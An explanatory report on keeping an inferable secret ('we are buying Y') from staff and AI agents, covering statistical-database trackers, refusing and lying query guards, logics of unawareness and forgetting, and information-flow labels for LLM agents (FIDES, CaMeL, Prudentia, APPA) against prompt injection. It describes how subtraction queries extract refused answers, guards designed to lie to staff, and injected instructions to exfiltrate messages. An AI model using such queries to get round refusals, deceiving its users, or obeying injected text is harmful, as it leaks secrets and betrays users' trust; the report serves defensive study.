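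To close the gap while d stays at 2, the firm has to raise premises, because relabelling axioms is the only way to change a computed level, as Knechtel notes. Baader and colleagues automate this with a search for the smallest set of axioms that can be relabelled to give a consequence the intended label. For 23,695 consequences of SNOMED CT, the fastest version took about ten and a half minutes and found a smallest set in practically every case. Relabelling the fewest axioms may not do the least damage, however. With the hotel bookings included, the search would select a instead of b and h, even if half the company needs the chief executive's calendar and nobody needs the hotel information.

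A blunter approach is to store all data at the system's highest level, which the US government's National Computer Security Center (NCSC) lists among its techniques for handling inference and aggregation. Nobody can then infer anything above their clearance from data they are allowed to read, but people with lower clearances can't read any of the data.

If the firm raises the clearance level of the right premises, it prevents d from being derived from its own labelled facts by its listed rules. The propagation formula alone does not prevent anything in any of the four senses.

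### Trackers

Database researchers faced the inference problem long before anyone worried about AI agents. An early example was the statistical database, which releases totals and averages for groups but is supposed to keep information about individuals private. Its operators usually refuse queries about very small groups. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this gives little protection.

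Their example is a database of twelve university employees that answers only questions about groups of two to ten people. The questioner knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, and wants her salary. The database refuses to give the total salary of female computer science professors, because that group has one member. So the questioner asks for two other totals:

- all women (five people): $90,000
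- all women except computer science professors (four people): $75,000

The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The second group is the "tracker", a permitted group that lets the questioner calculate an answer the database refused to give.

That tracker works only for Dodd. Denning and colleagues also describe a general one that works for everybody. Let n be the number of records, k the smallest group the database will answer about, and n − k the largest. Any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. If q(C) is the total for a forbidden small group C, then

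q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone).

Adding the totals for the first two groups on the right counts every record in C twice and every other record once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. The total for everyone is q(T) + q(not T), so the database never has to answer a question about a forbidden group. In the example, if T is the seven men, the result is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15, in thousands of dollars. The questioner could reuse the same T for any other employee.

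A stricter limit doesn't fix the scheme. Setting k above a quarter of n rules out general trackers, but a database that refuses every question about less than a quarter or more than three-quarters of its records is of little use. Denning and colleagues show that a database without a general tracker can still be insecure. They conclude that almost all databases have trackers and that finding one is usually easy.

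The same method could work against an agent that answers questions about a firm's spending. The agent may refuse to give the legal bill for the Y project, yet give the bill for all projects and the bill for all projects except Y. Each answer could pass a check that considers it alone, but subtracting the second from the first reveals the bill for Y. A guard therefore needs a record of earlier answers.

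Another defence is to make the answers slightly wrong. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, point out that harmless-looking statistics retain traces of the data behind them, and discuss adding random noise to hide individual records. Noise suits averages over large groups but is harder to apply to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the lawyers flew to Y's city.

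### Why no program can find every inference

Trackers use only arithmetic, but other inferences need other rules. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* distinguishes five types of inference and describes a way to look for them by auditing users' queries and the tables returned. One type relies on regularities in the data. For example, clerks may all earn the same salary even if vice-presidents do not, so a user who learns one clerk's salary knows them all. The method is not intended to detect every inference, and the paper describes the general problem as NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly.

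Bhavani Thuraisingham proved in 1990 that the general inference problem is unsolvable when the rules are unrestricted. No program can correctly determine, for every database and every set of rules, whether a user can infer a given secret. Alan Turing's halting problem shows why. Suppose the rules can simulate any computer program step by step, and add the rule "if program P ever stops, then d", where d is the secret. A user can then derive d if and only if P stops, so a perfect inference checker could determine for every P whether it stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

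The result still allows particular systems to be checked. SNOMED CT's language limits what an axiom can express, so a reasoner always finishes, and a small symbolic agent can derive only finitely many conclusions. But such a checker covers only inferences that fit the restricted language. The problem also extends beyond state and company secrets. Thuraisingham's *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties* treats the threat that data mining poses to privacy as a variation of it.

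### Refusing and lying

In controlled query evaluation, a guard answers logical questions and keeps a log of everything the user knows, starting with background knowledge and adding each answer. Before it answers a new question, it checks whether the answer and the log together imply a secret. In 1983, George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet analysed guards that refuse to answer. In 1995, Piero Bonatti, Sarit Kraus and V. S. Subrahmanian proposed guards that lie. Joachim Biskup later compared the two approaches and, with Bonatti, combined them.

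A refusal can itself give the secret away, as in the noninterference test. If the guard refuses to answer "are we buying Y?" only when the true answer would reveal the secret, the employee hears "no" when there is no deal and gets a refusal when there is one. Two other policies avoid this:

| Policy | If the firm is buying Y | If it isn't | What the employee learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the true answer is secret | refusal | "no" | whether there is a deal |
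| Refuse if either possible answer would reveal a secret | refusal | refusal | nothing |
| Lie if the true answer is secret | "no" | "no" | nothing |

The same policies apply when the employee asks about the clues instead. The log starts with r. The employee first asks whether bankers met the chief executive, and the guard can answer "yes" because a and r don't imply d. The employee then asks whether the lawyers flew to Y's city. A "yes" would complete the derivation, so a guard with the second policy refuses. It must also refuse if the lawyers didn't fly there, even though a "no" would be harmless, because otherwise a refusal would reveal that they did. If the employee had asked about the lawyers first, the guard would have answered that question and refused the one about the bankers.

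A lying guard says that the lawyers did not fly. It records this answer in the log and must keep later answers consistent with it, so a question about the lawyers' travel expenses may require another lie. The employee may also walk over to the legal department to look for the lawyers, who are in another city. Few firms would want an assistant that lies to their own staff, even though the method is logically sound.

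A guard that lies can also reach a question where both the truth and the lie would reveal a secret. Suppose that the firm has a second secret, that it is buying Z, and the employee asks "are we buying Y or Z?". A truthful "yes" reveals neither secret. But if the employee then asks about Y, "yes" reveals one secret, and "no" reveals the other by elimination. Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian therefore have the guard protect the statement "we are buying Y or Z" from the beginning, so it answers "no" to the first question. Biskup and Bonatti's combined guard lies when only the truth would reveal a secret, and refuses to answer when the lie would reveal one too. It can therefore answer the first question truthfully and refuse the second.

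These guards guarantee that at least one possible state of affairs fits every answer given and contains no deal. This is weaker than noninterference, which requires the same output for every version of the secret. It also only rules out certainty. After hearing that bankers met the chief executive, the employee may consider a deal quite likely, and the guard allows this as long as the log doesn't strictly imply one. Of the four things a safeguard might prevent, controlled query evaluation prevents disclosure and limits what the user can derive from the answers. The guard itself has full access to m and must represent d to check for it.

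### The list of rules

This calculation requires a complete list of the reasoner's rules and background knowledge. If r is missing from the list, {a, b} no longer counts as a derivation. The formula then gives need(d) = 2, which matches the classification, and the firm concludes that d is safe. Omissions can make the result too high but not too low. Adding a missing rule can add derivations but can't remove any, so the minimum can only stay the same or fall.

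The guard's log has the same weakness. A receptionist who saw the bankers arrive knows *a* without having asked about it. If the guard has no record of this, it will truthfully answer the question about the lawyers and reveal the missing half. The clerks' salaries pose a different problem, because the rule that connects them was never written down and exists only as a pattern in the data.

Baader and colleagues also assume that extra premises never cancel a conclusion, which holds in their logic but often fails in ordinary reasoning. Suppose a fact at level 1 records that the bankers and lawyers came about a loan. A manager who sees it would drop the idea of a takeover, while an employee who doesn't see it would still believe in one. Clearance then no longer works as a threshold, since the employee has less access but draws a conclusion that the manager doesn't.

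A firm can keep a complete list for a small symbolic program by extending it whenever someone adds a rule. It can't do this for a language model, which may combine facts that no one thought to connect. For an agent built on a language model, the computed need(d) is therefore only an upper limit on the clearance that suffices.

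## Can an agent avoid representing something without a rule that names it?

A guard that screens answers for the conclusion "we are buying Y" (d) has to represent d. This is harmless if the guard only limits what an employee hears, but it is a problem for a design like the Merkle Automaton, whose agent supposedly cannot represent d. Such an agent would have to screen its own reasoning for something it cannot represent.

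### A ban contains what it bans

Suppose the firm gives its level-0 agent the rule "never form the thought that we are buying Y". The rule contains d, and a program that applies it must compare each new thought with d. The program therefore always represents d, even when nobody asks about Y.

If the firm stored only a hash of d and compared it with the hash of every sentence the agent forms, it would find a match only after the agent had formed d, too late to prevent the representation. A rule that mentions only levels, such as "form no thought above level 0", avoids naming d, but something must then assign a level to each new thought. The join of the premises, the bankers' meeting (a) and the lawyers' flight (b), is only level 0, so whatever assigns the levels must recognise d by its content to give it level 2.

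This argument applies to whatever runs the check, which need not be the part of the agent that reasons. A separate checker with clearance 2 could inspect each step in advance. The reasoner submits the premises and the rule it wants to apply, and the checker works out the conclusion and passes it on only if the reasoner's clearance is high enough. Only the checker has to represent d.

However, a refusal also gives the reasoner information. Suppose it submits a, b and the rule that such visits mean a purchase is coming (r). After the refusal it still has all three, and r contains the idea of a purchase, so the reasoner can assemble d itself. To prevent this, the firm would have to withhold r as well, or build a reasoner that can't read its own rules.

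The pattern of refusals can also reveal the secret, as it can with the guards that answer employees' questions, so the checker would have to stop all reasoning about purchases. The reasoner could then know that a subject is off limits without knowing what it contains. The economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini make the same distinction in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998). They find it plausible that someone knows there is something they are unaware of, but unreasonable that they know exactly what it is, because knowing that would make them aware of it.

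### Logical omniscience

An agent that lacks d is hard to describe in the usual logic of knowledge, which works with possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. An agent's information rules out some worlds and leaves others open, and the agent knows whatever is true in all the open ones. Bjerring (2010) explains in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces* that every possible world obeys the laws of logic, so an agent described this way knows every logical truth. It also knows everything that follows from what it knows. Logicians call this logical omniscience. If a, b and r are true in every open world, d is too, so the model cannot describe an agent that knows a, b and r but not d.

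One remedy is to add impossible worlds, in which logic can fail. A world where a, b and r are true and d is false would then count as open. But Bjerring points out that if anything can happen in an impossible world, the agent may know no logic at all. It is much harder to describe an agent that reasons competently but not perfectly. In *Problems in Epistemic Space*, Bjerring measures competence by the number of steps an agent can take. Getting from "A and B" to A takes one step, and getting from "(A and B) and C" to A takes two.

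Suppose an impossible world makes every sentence either true or false, with a, b and r true and d false, even though d can be proved from the other three. The proof starts with truths and ends with a falsehood, so some step in it must lead from truths to a falsehood. An agent that gets single steps right would notice that step and rule the world out, however long the proof is. Bjerring examines several ways of constructing a suitable space of worlds and concludes that a successful one is hard, if not impossible, to find.

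The firm wants an agent that does not infer d but reasons well about everything else. Weakening the agent's logic is unlikely to produce one.

### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) instead requires an agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. It distinguishes implicit knowledge, which is whatever holds in all the open worlds, from explicit knowledge, which also requires awareness. The full version of the article (1988) traces logical omniscience to several sources. This matters for secrecy because an agent that only lacks time may reach d later, whereas faster reasoning will not help an agent that lacks the concept of a purchase.

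One way to specify what an agent is aware of is to list the sentences to exclude, but that list would have to include d, so it would still be a rule that names d. The other way is to list the permitted words and let the agent form any sentence it can build from them. If the list covers only rooms, times and colleagues' names, the agent can't form d, even though no rule mentions d and whoever wrote the list may never have thought about acquisitions.

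An agent can avoid representing something without a rule that names it if its builders begin by specifying what it may express. Whether this restriction lasts depends on what else the agent can express by combining the permitted words.

### Why one set of states is not enough

Economists usually describe knowledge with a set Ω of states of the world. An event E is a set of states, for example all those in which the firm is buying Y. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ stands for "all other states". Dekel and colleagues start from three conditions on unawareness:

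- Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of E.
- AU introspection: an agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

A further condition, necessitation, concerns knowledge in general: the agent always knows whatever is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω. The theorem is that an agent meeting all four conditions is never unaware of anything. The proof takes three lines:

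1. By AU introspection and then plausibility, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
2. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty. So ¬K(U(E)) is Ω, which gives U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).
3. By necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty and U(E) is empty too.

Suppose the agent is unaware of the deal. Then it is also unaware of its own unawareness, so it can't know that it doesn't know it is unaware. But "the agent doesn't know that it is unaware of the deal" is true in every state, and the agent is assumed to know everything that is true in every state.

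Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. Many models also assume monotonicity, which means that an agent that knows an event knows everything the event implies. With monotonicity in place of necessitation, an agent that is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues construct a three-state example that drops both assumptions and allows some unawareness. But in one state, the agent is aware of a statement without knowing that the statement implies itself. If the agent must know such trivialities, then an agent that is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

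An example with Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson shows where an earlier approach fails. A dog would bark at a human intruder and a cat would howl at a canine one. When neither makes a sound, Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson still considers a human intruder, a canine intruder and no intruder all possible. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder and doesn't know that he doesn't know it, so by the approach's definition he seems unaware of that possibility. But the state with no intruder is also the state in which Watson is unaware of human intruders, and the same definition makes him aware of that state. He is therefore aware of being unaware of human intruders, which violates AU introspection.

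Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the modeller's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. Each of the modeller's states specifies whether the firm is buying Y, so an agent that reasons with them is using descriptions that mention the deal. The standard model also assumes that if two statements are true in the same states, an agent aware of one is aware of the other. If d were defined as "a and b", an agent that could think about the two visits together would therefore be aware of d.

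Not everyone accepts that the theorem rules out standard models. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the proof doesn't establish this, and that standard models may fail for only one of three notions of awareness. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard model but revises necessitation, arguing that an agent with real gaps in its awareness violates it anyway. The dispute is about which mathematics best describes unawareness, not whether an agent can be unaware of something.

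### A separate vocabulary for each level

Dekel and colleagues sketch a solution in which the agent has its own states, where some statements are neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006) develops a general model for several agents, which replaces the single set of states with several sets that differ in vocabulary.

With the symbols a, b and d there are eight states, one for each combination of true and false. With only a and b there are four. Erasing the value of d turns each of the eight states into one of the four. An agent that reasons with the four states can know every logical truth about a and b, although it has no state in which d is true or false. The proof fails for this agent at its second line. The four states without d belong neither to an event about d nor to its negation, so "all the states where the agent doesn't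 know this" no longer includes every state.

This fits the firm's clearance scheme well, because each level could have its own vocabulary, with level 0's contained in level 1's and level 1's in level 2's. The deal team's agent could then describe what the employee's agent lacks, but the employee's agent could not. *Unawareness of Theorems* also uses several sets of states, to study otherwise rational agents that make mistakes because they are unaware of a theorem. An agent that knows a and b but has never come across r is in much the same position.

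### Forgetting a word

The firm may already have a large store of facts and want to produce a level-0 version of it. Lin and Reiter (1994), in *Forget It!*, proposed an operation for removing a symbol from such a store. For simple statements that are either true or false, it uses a formula from George Boole's work of 1854:

forget(T, p) = T[p/true] ∨ T[p/false],

where T is everything in the store and ∨ means "or". To forget p, write T out twice, once with p replaced by "true" and once with p replaced by "false", and keep only the claim that at least one version holds.

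Suppose that the store contains a and b and defines d as "a and b":

T = a ∧ b ∧ (d ↔ (a ∧ b)),

where ∧ means "and" and ↔ means "if and only if". With "true" in place of d, T reduces to a ∧ b. With "false" it contradicts itself, since it says that a and b are both true and also that they aren't. The result is therefore a ∧ b. The symbol d has gone, but anyone who reads the store can introduce a new symbol for "a and b" and have d back under another name.

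The amount that forgetting d removes depends on how d is connected to the rest of the store. Let t stand for "staff may not trade shares in Y".

| Store | After forgetting d | What is left of the secret |
|---|---|---|
| d, connected to nothing else | nothing | nothing |
| d, and "if d then t" | t | a trading ban that needs explaining |
| a, b and r | a and b | both clues, without the rule |
| a, b and "d means a and b" | a and b | everything except the word |

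Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, defines the result of forgetting a symbol, in any logic, as all the consequences of the store that don't mention that symbol. This is why the trading ban survives. Delgrande suggests security and privacy as possible applications, and *Forgetting in Answer Set Programming* mentions court orders to delete illegally acquired information. But forgetting is awkward for keeping secrets, because it preserves consequences that often reveal the secret. It is safer to build the level-0 store from level-0 facts than to take the full store and forget d.

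Removing a symbol removes information only if the remaining symbols can't define it. For a finite list of yes-or-no facts, the firm can test whether they define d by looking for two situations that obey all its general rules and agree on every remaining symbol but differ on d. If no such pair exists, the remaining symbols define d, as they do when d means "a and b". If r is the only rule, such a pair exists, because a firm may or may not be buying Y when no lawyers have flown anywhere. Forgetting d then also removes r, which mentions d. The agent is left with a and b but can't connect them to a purchase, although an employee who knows r still can.

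### Forgetting a fact

In a more realistic store, d is a sentence such as Buys(firm, Y) rather than a single symbol, and it is built from words that the agent needs for other purposes. Delgrande shows that forgetting does not work on whole sentences. If the firm keeps every consequence that doesn't contain the exact sentence Buys(firm, Y), it also keeps "the firm is buying something identical to Y", which implies the original sentence.

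The firm therefore has to remove either the word "buys" or the name Y. Without "buys", the agent can't record an order for printer paper. If the firm removes Y instead, the agent can't answer questions about Y as a customer and may still hold much of the secret, because forgetting a name replaces it with "something". In Delgrande's example, forgetting "John" in "John and Sue are students, and John is not Sue" leaves the information that there is a student other than Sue. Suppose the firm's store contains the facts that the firm is buying Y and that Y makes lifts and has its head office in Lyon. Forgetting Y then leaves "we are buying some company that makes lifts and has its head office in Lyon". If only one company fits, this description identifies Y as well as the name did.

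Delgrande recommends removing a single fact by contraction, in which the agent gives up a belief but keeps its vocabulary. Nayak, Chen and Lin (2007) likewise distinguish discarding a belief from forgetting, which moves the agent's knowledge into a less expressive language. Contraction loses less other information. Delgrande imagines a knowledge base with outdated information about when hummingbirds arrive in spring. Forgetting the word "hummingbird" to correct this would also remove the information about their size and colouring.

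But to give up d by contraction, the agent must also give up a, b or r, or it will derive d again, and logic doesn't determine which of the three should go. The firm faced the same choice when it considered which clue to move to a higher level. After contraction, the agent can still form d, ask whether it is true and look for evidence. So contraction can stop the agent from deriving d, at least until new clues arrive, but not from representing it.

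### When non-representation is coherent

A symbolic agent can't represent d if its language has no expression for d and no way to build one from its other words. The firm must also control how the language grows. For example, an employee might type "when bankers and lawyers both visit a company, call it a takeover", which supplies a missing word and a rule for using it. The program must either reject new definitions or send them to a checker at level 2, whose refusals could again leak information.

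The agent's vocabulary must not depend on the secret either, or an employee may notice that Y vanished from it on the day talks began. The firm therefore has to decide in advance which subjects to leave out of the vocabulary, such as buying companies.

These conditions are realistic for a program that books rooms. They are much harder to meet for a general office assistant, because a larger vocabulary offers more ways to define whatever the firm left out. A language model can adopt a new definition during a conversation, so the firm can't fix the model's vocabulary in advance.

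## Can labels follow information through an agent built on a language model?

A language model can learn a new word during a conversation, so a firm cannot fix in advance what the model can express. The firm can still control which documents reach the model and where the model's output goes. Information-flow control attaches a label to every piece of data, carries the labels through the agent's work, and checks them before the agent does anything that other people can see.

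Researchers brought this method to agents mainly because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. The instructions might be to send the user's latest message to an outside address. Filters and special training make these attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out. Labels can record that a text came from an outsider, and software can act on that record without understanding the text. Labels can also record who is allowed to read something, so they might suit the firm that is buying company Y. All staff at the firm are allowed to know that bankers met the chief executive (a) and that lawyers flew to Y's city (b), but only the deal team is allowed to see the board memo (m) or know that "we are buying Y" (d).

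### Labels in the planning loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that Microsoft researchers built around the usual agent loop. At each turn, a program called the planner either sends the conversation so far to the language model, calls a tool, or finishes with an answer to the user. The model's replies can request tool calls, and whatever a tool returns goes into the conversation for the next turn.

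FIDES labels every message, tool argument and tool result. The confidentiality part of a label records who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether it comes from a trusted source. As in Denning's lattice, anything the model writes gets the join of all the labels in its prompt. A tool's result gets

label(result) = label(call) ⊕ label(arguments) ⊕ label(data the tool may read).

The confidentiality part of a label can be a level or a list of permitted readers. With lists, the join keeps only the people on every list. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

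Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels against two rules. Under the first, a tool with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, may run only if no untrusted data went into the decision to call it. Under the second, a message may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. The engine is ordinary code outside the model, so the same labels always lead to the same decision, however persuasive an email is.

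The firm would have to tighten this in two places. FIDES treats the user as trusted and by default doesn't check the final answer, though Costa and colleagues explain how to extend the check to it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), whose planner Prudentia builds on FIDES, lets an outgoing message pass if it satisfies either the rule about recipients or the rule about untrusted input. An agent that had read m and nothing untrusted could then send m to all staff, on the assumption that its user intended this. That is sensible when the user is cleared and the attacker is outside the firm, but in the company-Y case the user is the uncleared person, so the rule about recipients has to apply to every message and to the final answer.

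### Keeping the memo out of the conversation

If m enters the conversation, everything the model writes afterwards has level 2. FIDES avoids this by hiding some data from the model. When a tool returns data whose label is not at or below the conversation's label, the planner stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in later tool calls, and the planner fills in the content after the model makes the call.

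Suppose one assistant serves the whole firm, and a member of the deal team asks it to forward the memo to a colleague on the team. The file tool returns m, the planner stores it as #read_file_0, and the model calls the mail tool to send #read_file_0 to the colleague. The colleague is allowed to read m, so the message passes the check. The model has completed the task without m entering its prompt, and the conversation is still at level 0.

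This works for tasks whose steps don't depend on what the documents contain. But for a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", the planner needs to know what is on the list. It can inspect the variable, but this copies the content into the conversation and permanently raises the label of the whole conversation. Alternatively, it can put a question to a second, isolated language model that has no tools. That model reads the variable, and its answer goes into a new variable. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

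FIDES adds a way for the planner to limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. The label records this restriction, so a policy can let a yes-or-no answer into the conversation while keeping out free text. Costa and colleagues reason that an attacker can't fit an instruction into a single bit. This makes sense for prompt injection, but a single bit can reveal a secret. If the isolated model answers yes to "Does this memo say we are buying Y?", the conversation now contains d.

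Variable names can also reveal information about hidden data. In Costa and colleagues' examples, a name includes the tool and field the data came from. If a planner searches the firm's files for "Y" and gets a hidden item back, its model can infer that something restricted about Y exists, and could mention this to the employee.

### What FIDES guarantees

While m stays in a variable, the planner's model has no access to it. The isolated model may read m in full, so FIDES prevents access for only one part of the agent. The policy check is there to prevent disclosure, and Costa and colleagues show that it can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let s₁ and s₂ be two versions of the firm's stored data that agree on everything at level 0, and let g be the effect that one particular sequence of steps has on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

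g(s₁) and g(s₂) also agree on everything at level 0.

So no sequence of steps may copy restricted data anywhere ordinary staff can see. But which sequence the agent follows can still depend on the secret. Suppose the agent's weekly task is to search the files for news and then send all staff a digest. In a week without a deal, it finds nothing restricted and sends the digest. In a week with a deal, it finds m and inspects it, the conversation rises to level 2, and the policy engine blocks the digest. Both sequences satisfy explicit secrecy, yet an employee can learn something from the missing digest.

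Costa and colleagues acknowledge leaks of this kind. Noninterference would rule them out by requiring that everything an uncleared observer sees be the same whatever the secret is. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive for agents, because in effect it would forbid any tool call with publicly visible results after any call that might have read a secret. Their model also leaves out timing and treats the language model as deterministic.

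CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, gives the planner less freedom than FIDES does. Both keep untrusted tool results in variables, but according to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on those results, whereas FIDES lets the agent inspect them. If an agent plans to send the digest and fixes that plan before it searches the files, it will send the digest in both weeks, as long as the plan has no branch that depends on what the search finds. This restriction prevents CaMeL from completing some useful tasks, such as the jobs on a to-do list, which an agent cannot plan without reading the list.

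### Benchmark results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated environments. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, and after the removal of cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without defences. FIDES with its policy checks switched off let 21 through. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any of the planners, including the basic one, so the comparison comes down to how many ordinary tasks each could still complete:

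| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average fell from 84% without checks to 42% for the basic agent with checks, and FIDES scored 8 points higher than that agent. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because many of the tools there are allowed to run on untrusted data, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points. With the policy checks off, hiding data lowered the score by 23.7 points with GPT-4o but only 6.3 with o1.

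These results don't show how well an agent works when m is in a variable, because in the tests FIDES put data into variables only if it was untrusted. Confidential data stayed in the conversation, and the policy engine had to prevent it from leaving. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its tests because current frontier models resist AgentDojo's attacks without any defence. Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence today, and the case for FIDES rests more on the formal guarantee.

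### Labels that only go up

Inspecting variables brings back what security researchers call label creep, the problem that hiding them was meant to solve. The label of a conversation is the join of the labels of everything in it, so it never becomes less restrictive as the conversation grows. For example, an agent might read one email to Ana, Ben and Cleo, another to Ben, Cleo and Dan, and a third to Dan and Eva. Nobody is on all three lists, so nobody may read a summary of the emails, even though none of them was especially secret. In the company-Y case, m alone prevents the agent from telling a level-0 employee anything.

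Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the tightening eventually stops. With n possible readers and t degrees of trust, a label can become stricter at most n + t − 1 times, or 201 times in a firm with 200 staff and two degrees of trust. But the final label may forbid the agent from telling anyone anything.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, pass on only the labels of inputs that mattered to the answer. Their program first lets the model answer from the full set of documents C. It then picks a lower label and keeps only the documents at or below it, which form a smaller set C′. The lower label is acceptable if

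U(C) − U(C′) ≤ λ.

U measures how well the model predicts its original answer from the given documents, and λ is the loss the operator tolerates. The program looks for the lowest acceptable label, runs the model again on the documents that remain, and returns the new answer with that label. If m and a notice about the canteen are both in the prompt and the employee asks when lunch starts, removing m hardly changes U, so the employee gets a level-0 answer.

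The search takes little compute because the program tries labels instead of combinations of documents. Twenty documents have more than a million subsets, but the firm has only three levels. The method finds every lowest acceptable label if extra documents never make the model's prediction worse. Sometimes they do, so in practice the search is a heuristic.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on invented personal details, news articles, and conversations between an agent and its tools. They used the personal details to test large numbers of documents and the news articles to test long prose. On each dataset, the method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases and improved on the cautious label in at least 50%. In over 85% of cases from the agent conversations, it gave a more permissive label than a method that asks the model to predict the label.

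This is a real gain for integrity, but it does less to protect secrets, even though the second run never includes m. Suppose the employee asks for news about Y. If m describes a purchase, it changes the answer so much that no lower label is acceptable, and the employee gets nothing. If m is about something else, the employee gets an answer, so the refusal again reveals the purchase. The firm could avoid this by running the model only on level-0 documents from the start, but it would then again need a separate agent for each level.

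### Planning around labels and recovering from blocks

The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it can trigger a block that it could have avoided. Prudentia gives the model the labels and rules that apply, and requires a justification before the model opens a variable. Prudentia can also prompt a human to endorse untrusted data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

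Kolluri and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed without needing human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1%, FIDES 50.1%, and a basic agent with labels 35.5%. A basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 across all tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

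Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for secrets. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting a human lower the confidentiality label of data, but decided that whether this is appropriate depends too much on the situation. They prefer to have a human approve individual messages. In the company-Y case, someone on the deal team would have to do this, since the employee can't be shown what needs approving.

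APPA addresses what happens after the policy engine blocks a call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an agent cannot unblock a message by reading more, because reading can only tighten the label. Someone with the authority can approve that one call without changing the conversation's label, or a trusted program can remove the restricted parts of the data.

An agent can also avoid the problem by creating a child branch, which is a temporary copy of the conversation. The child starts with the parent's label and reads the restricted document. If the parent then discards the child, the parent's label doesn't change. If the child instead returns a result as it stands, and that result has a stricter label, the parent must accept that label for its own conversation. To avoid this, the parent can fix the form of the result beforehand, for example as a number within a set range, with no free text.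 Kravchenko and colleagues stress that restricting the form doesn't make the content public. Someone still has to decide that the parent may have even a yes or no derived from the restricted document. Discarding the child also can't undo anything it has done outside the conversation, such as sending a message.

APPA also checks the label that a call would produce, which matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one test, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient. Checking the conversation's label before the call would find nothing wrong, because the tool has not yet read the ledger, and by the time the call finishes the email has been sent.

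Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on a set of 24 agent-security tasks and on 20 office scenarios of their own. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and APPA completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of tasks in the office scenarios. That fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without suggested ways around a block. Two configurations based on FIDES did much worse on these scenarios, completing 36–46% of tasks and letting through 26–35% of attacks. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote those configurations themselves, and the policies left out several restrictions that the scenarios test. The 1,320 runs also repeat the same 44 task designs, which limits their variety.

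### What the labels miss

All these systems label information as it enters the conversation, so parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights, carries no label. Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that the model itself is trusted and public. If the firm had trained its model on m, FIDES would give level 0 to an answer that repeated m from memory, as long as the prompt contained nothing restricted.

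Labels also don't prevent the model from inferring d. A model that has never encountered m can still conclude d from a and b, and the system labels that conclusion 0, so every rule allows the agent to tell the employee.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction's description because it was untrusted. The agent decided that the amount was suspiciously large and changed the password without opening the description. Costa and colleagues count this as permissible because the agent used only trusted data. This is one simple case, but an agent that guessed the subject of a hidden memo from related calendars would also pass the check.

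Siddiqui and colleagues' method could at least serve as an alarm. If m, a and b are all in the prompt and the model answers "we are buying Y", the method tests whether a and b alone would have made that answer almost as likely. If so, it labels the answer 0. This is an experimental version of the calculation that finds the lowest clearance from which someone can derive a conclusion, with the model replacing the list of rules. A firm that classifies d at 2 would see that the answer's label is lower and know that a and b reveal the deal. However, the test covers only documents in the prompt, and someone has to recognise the answer as d.

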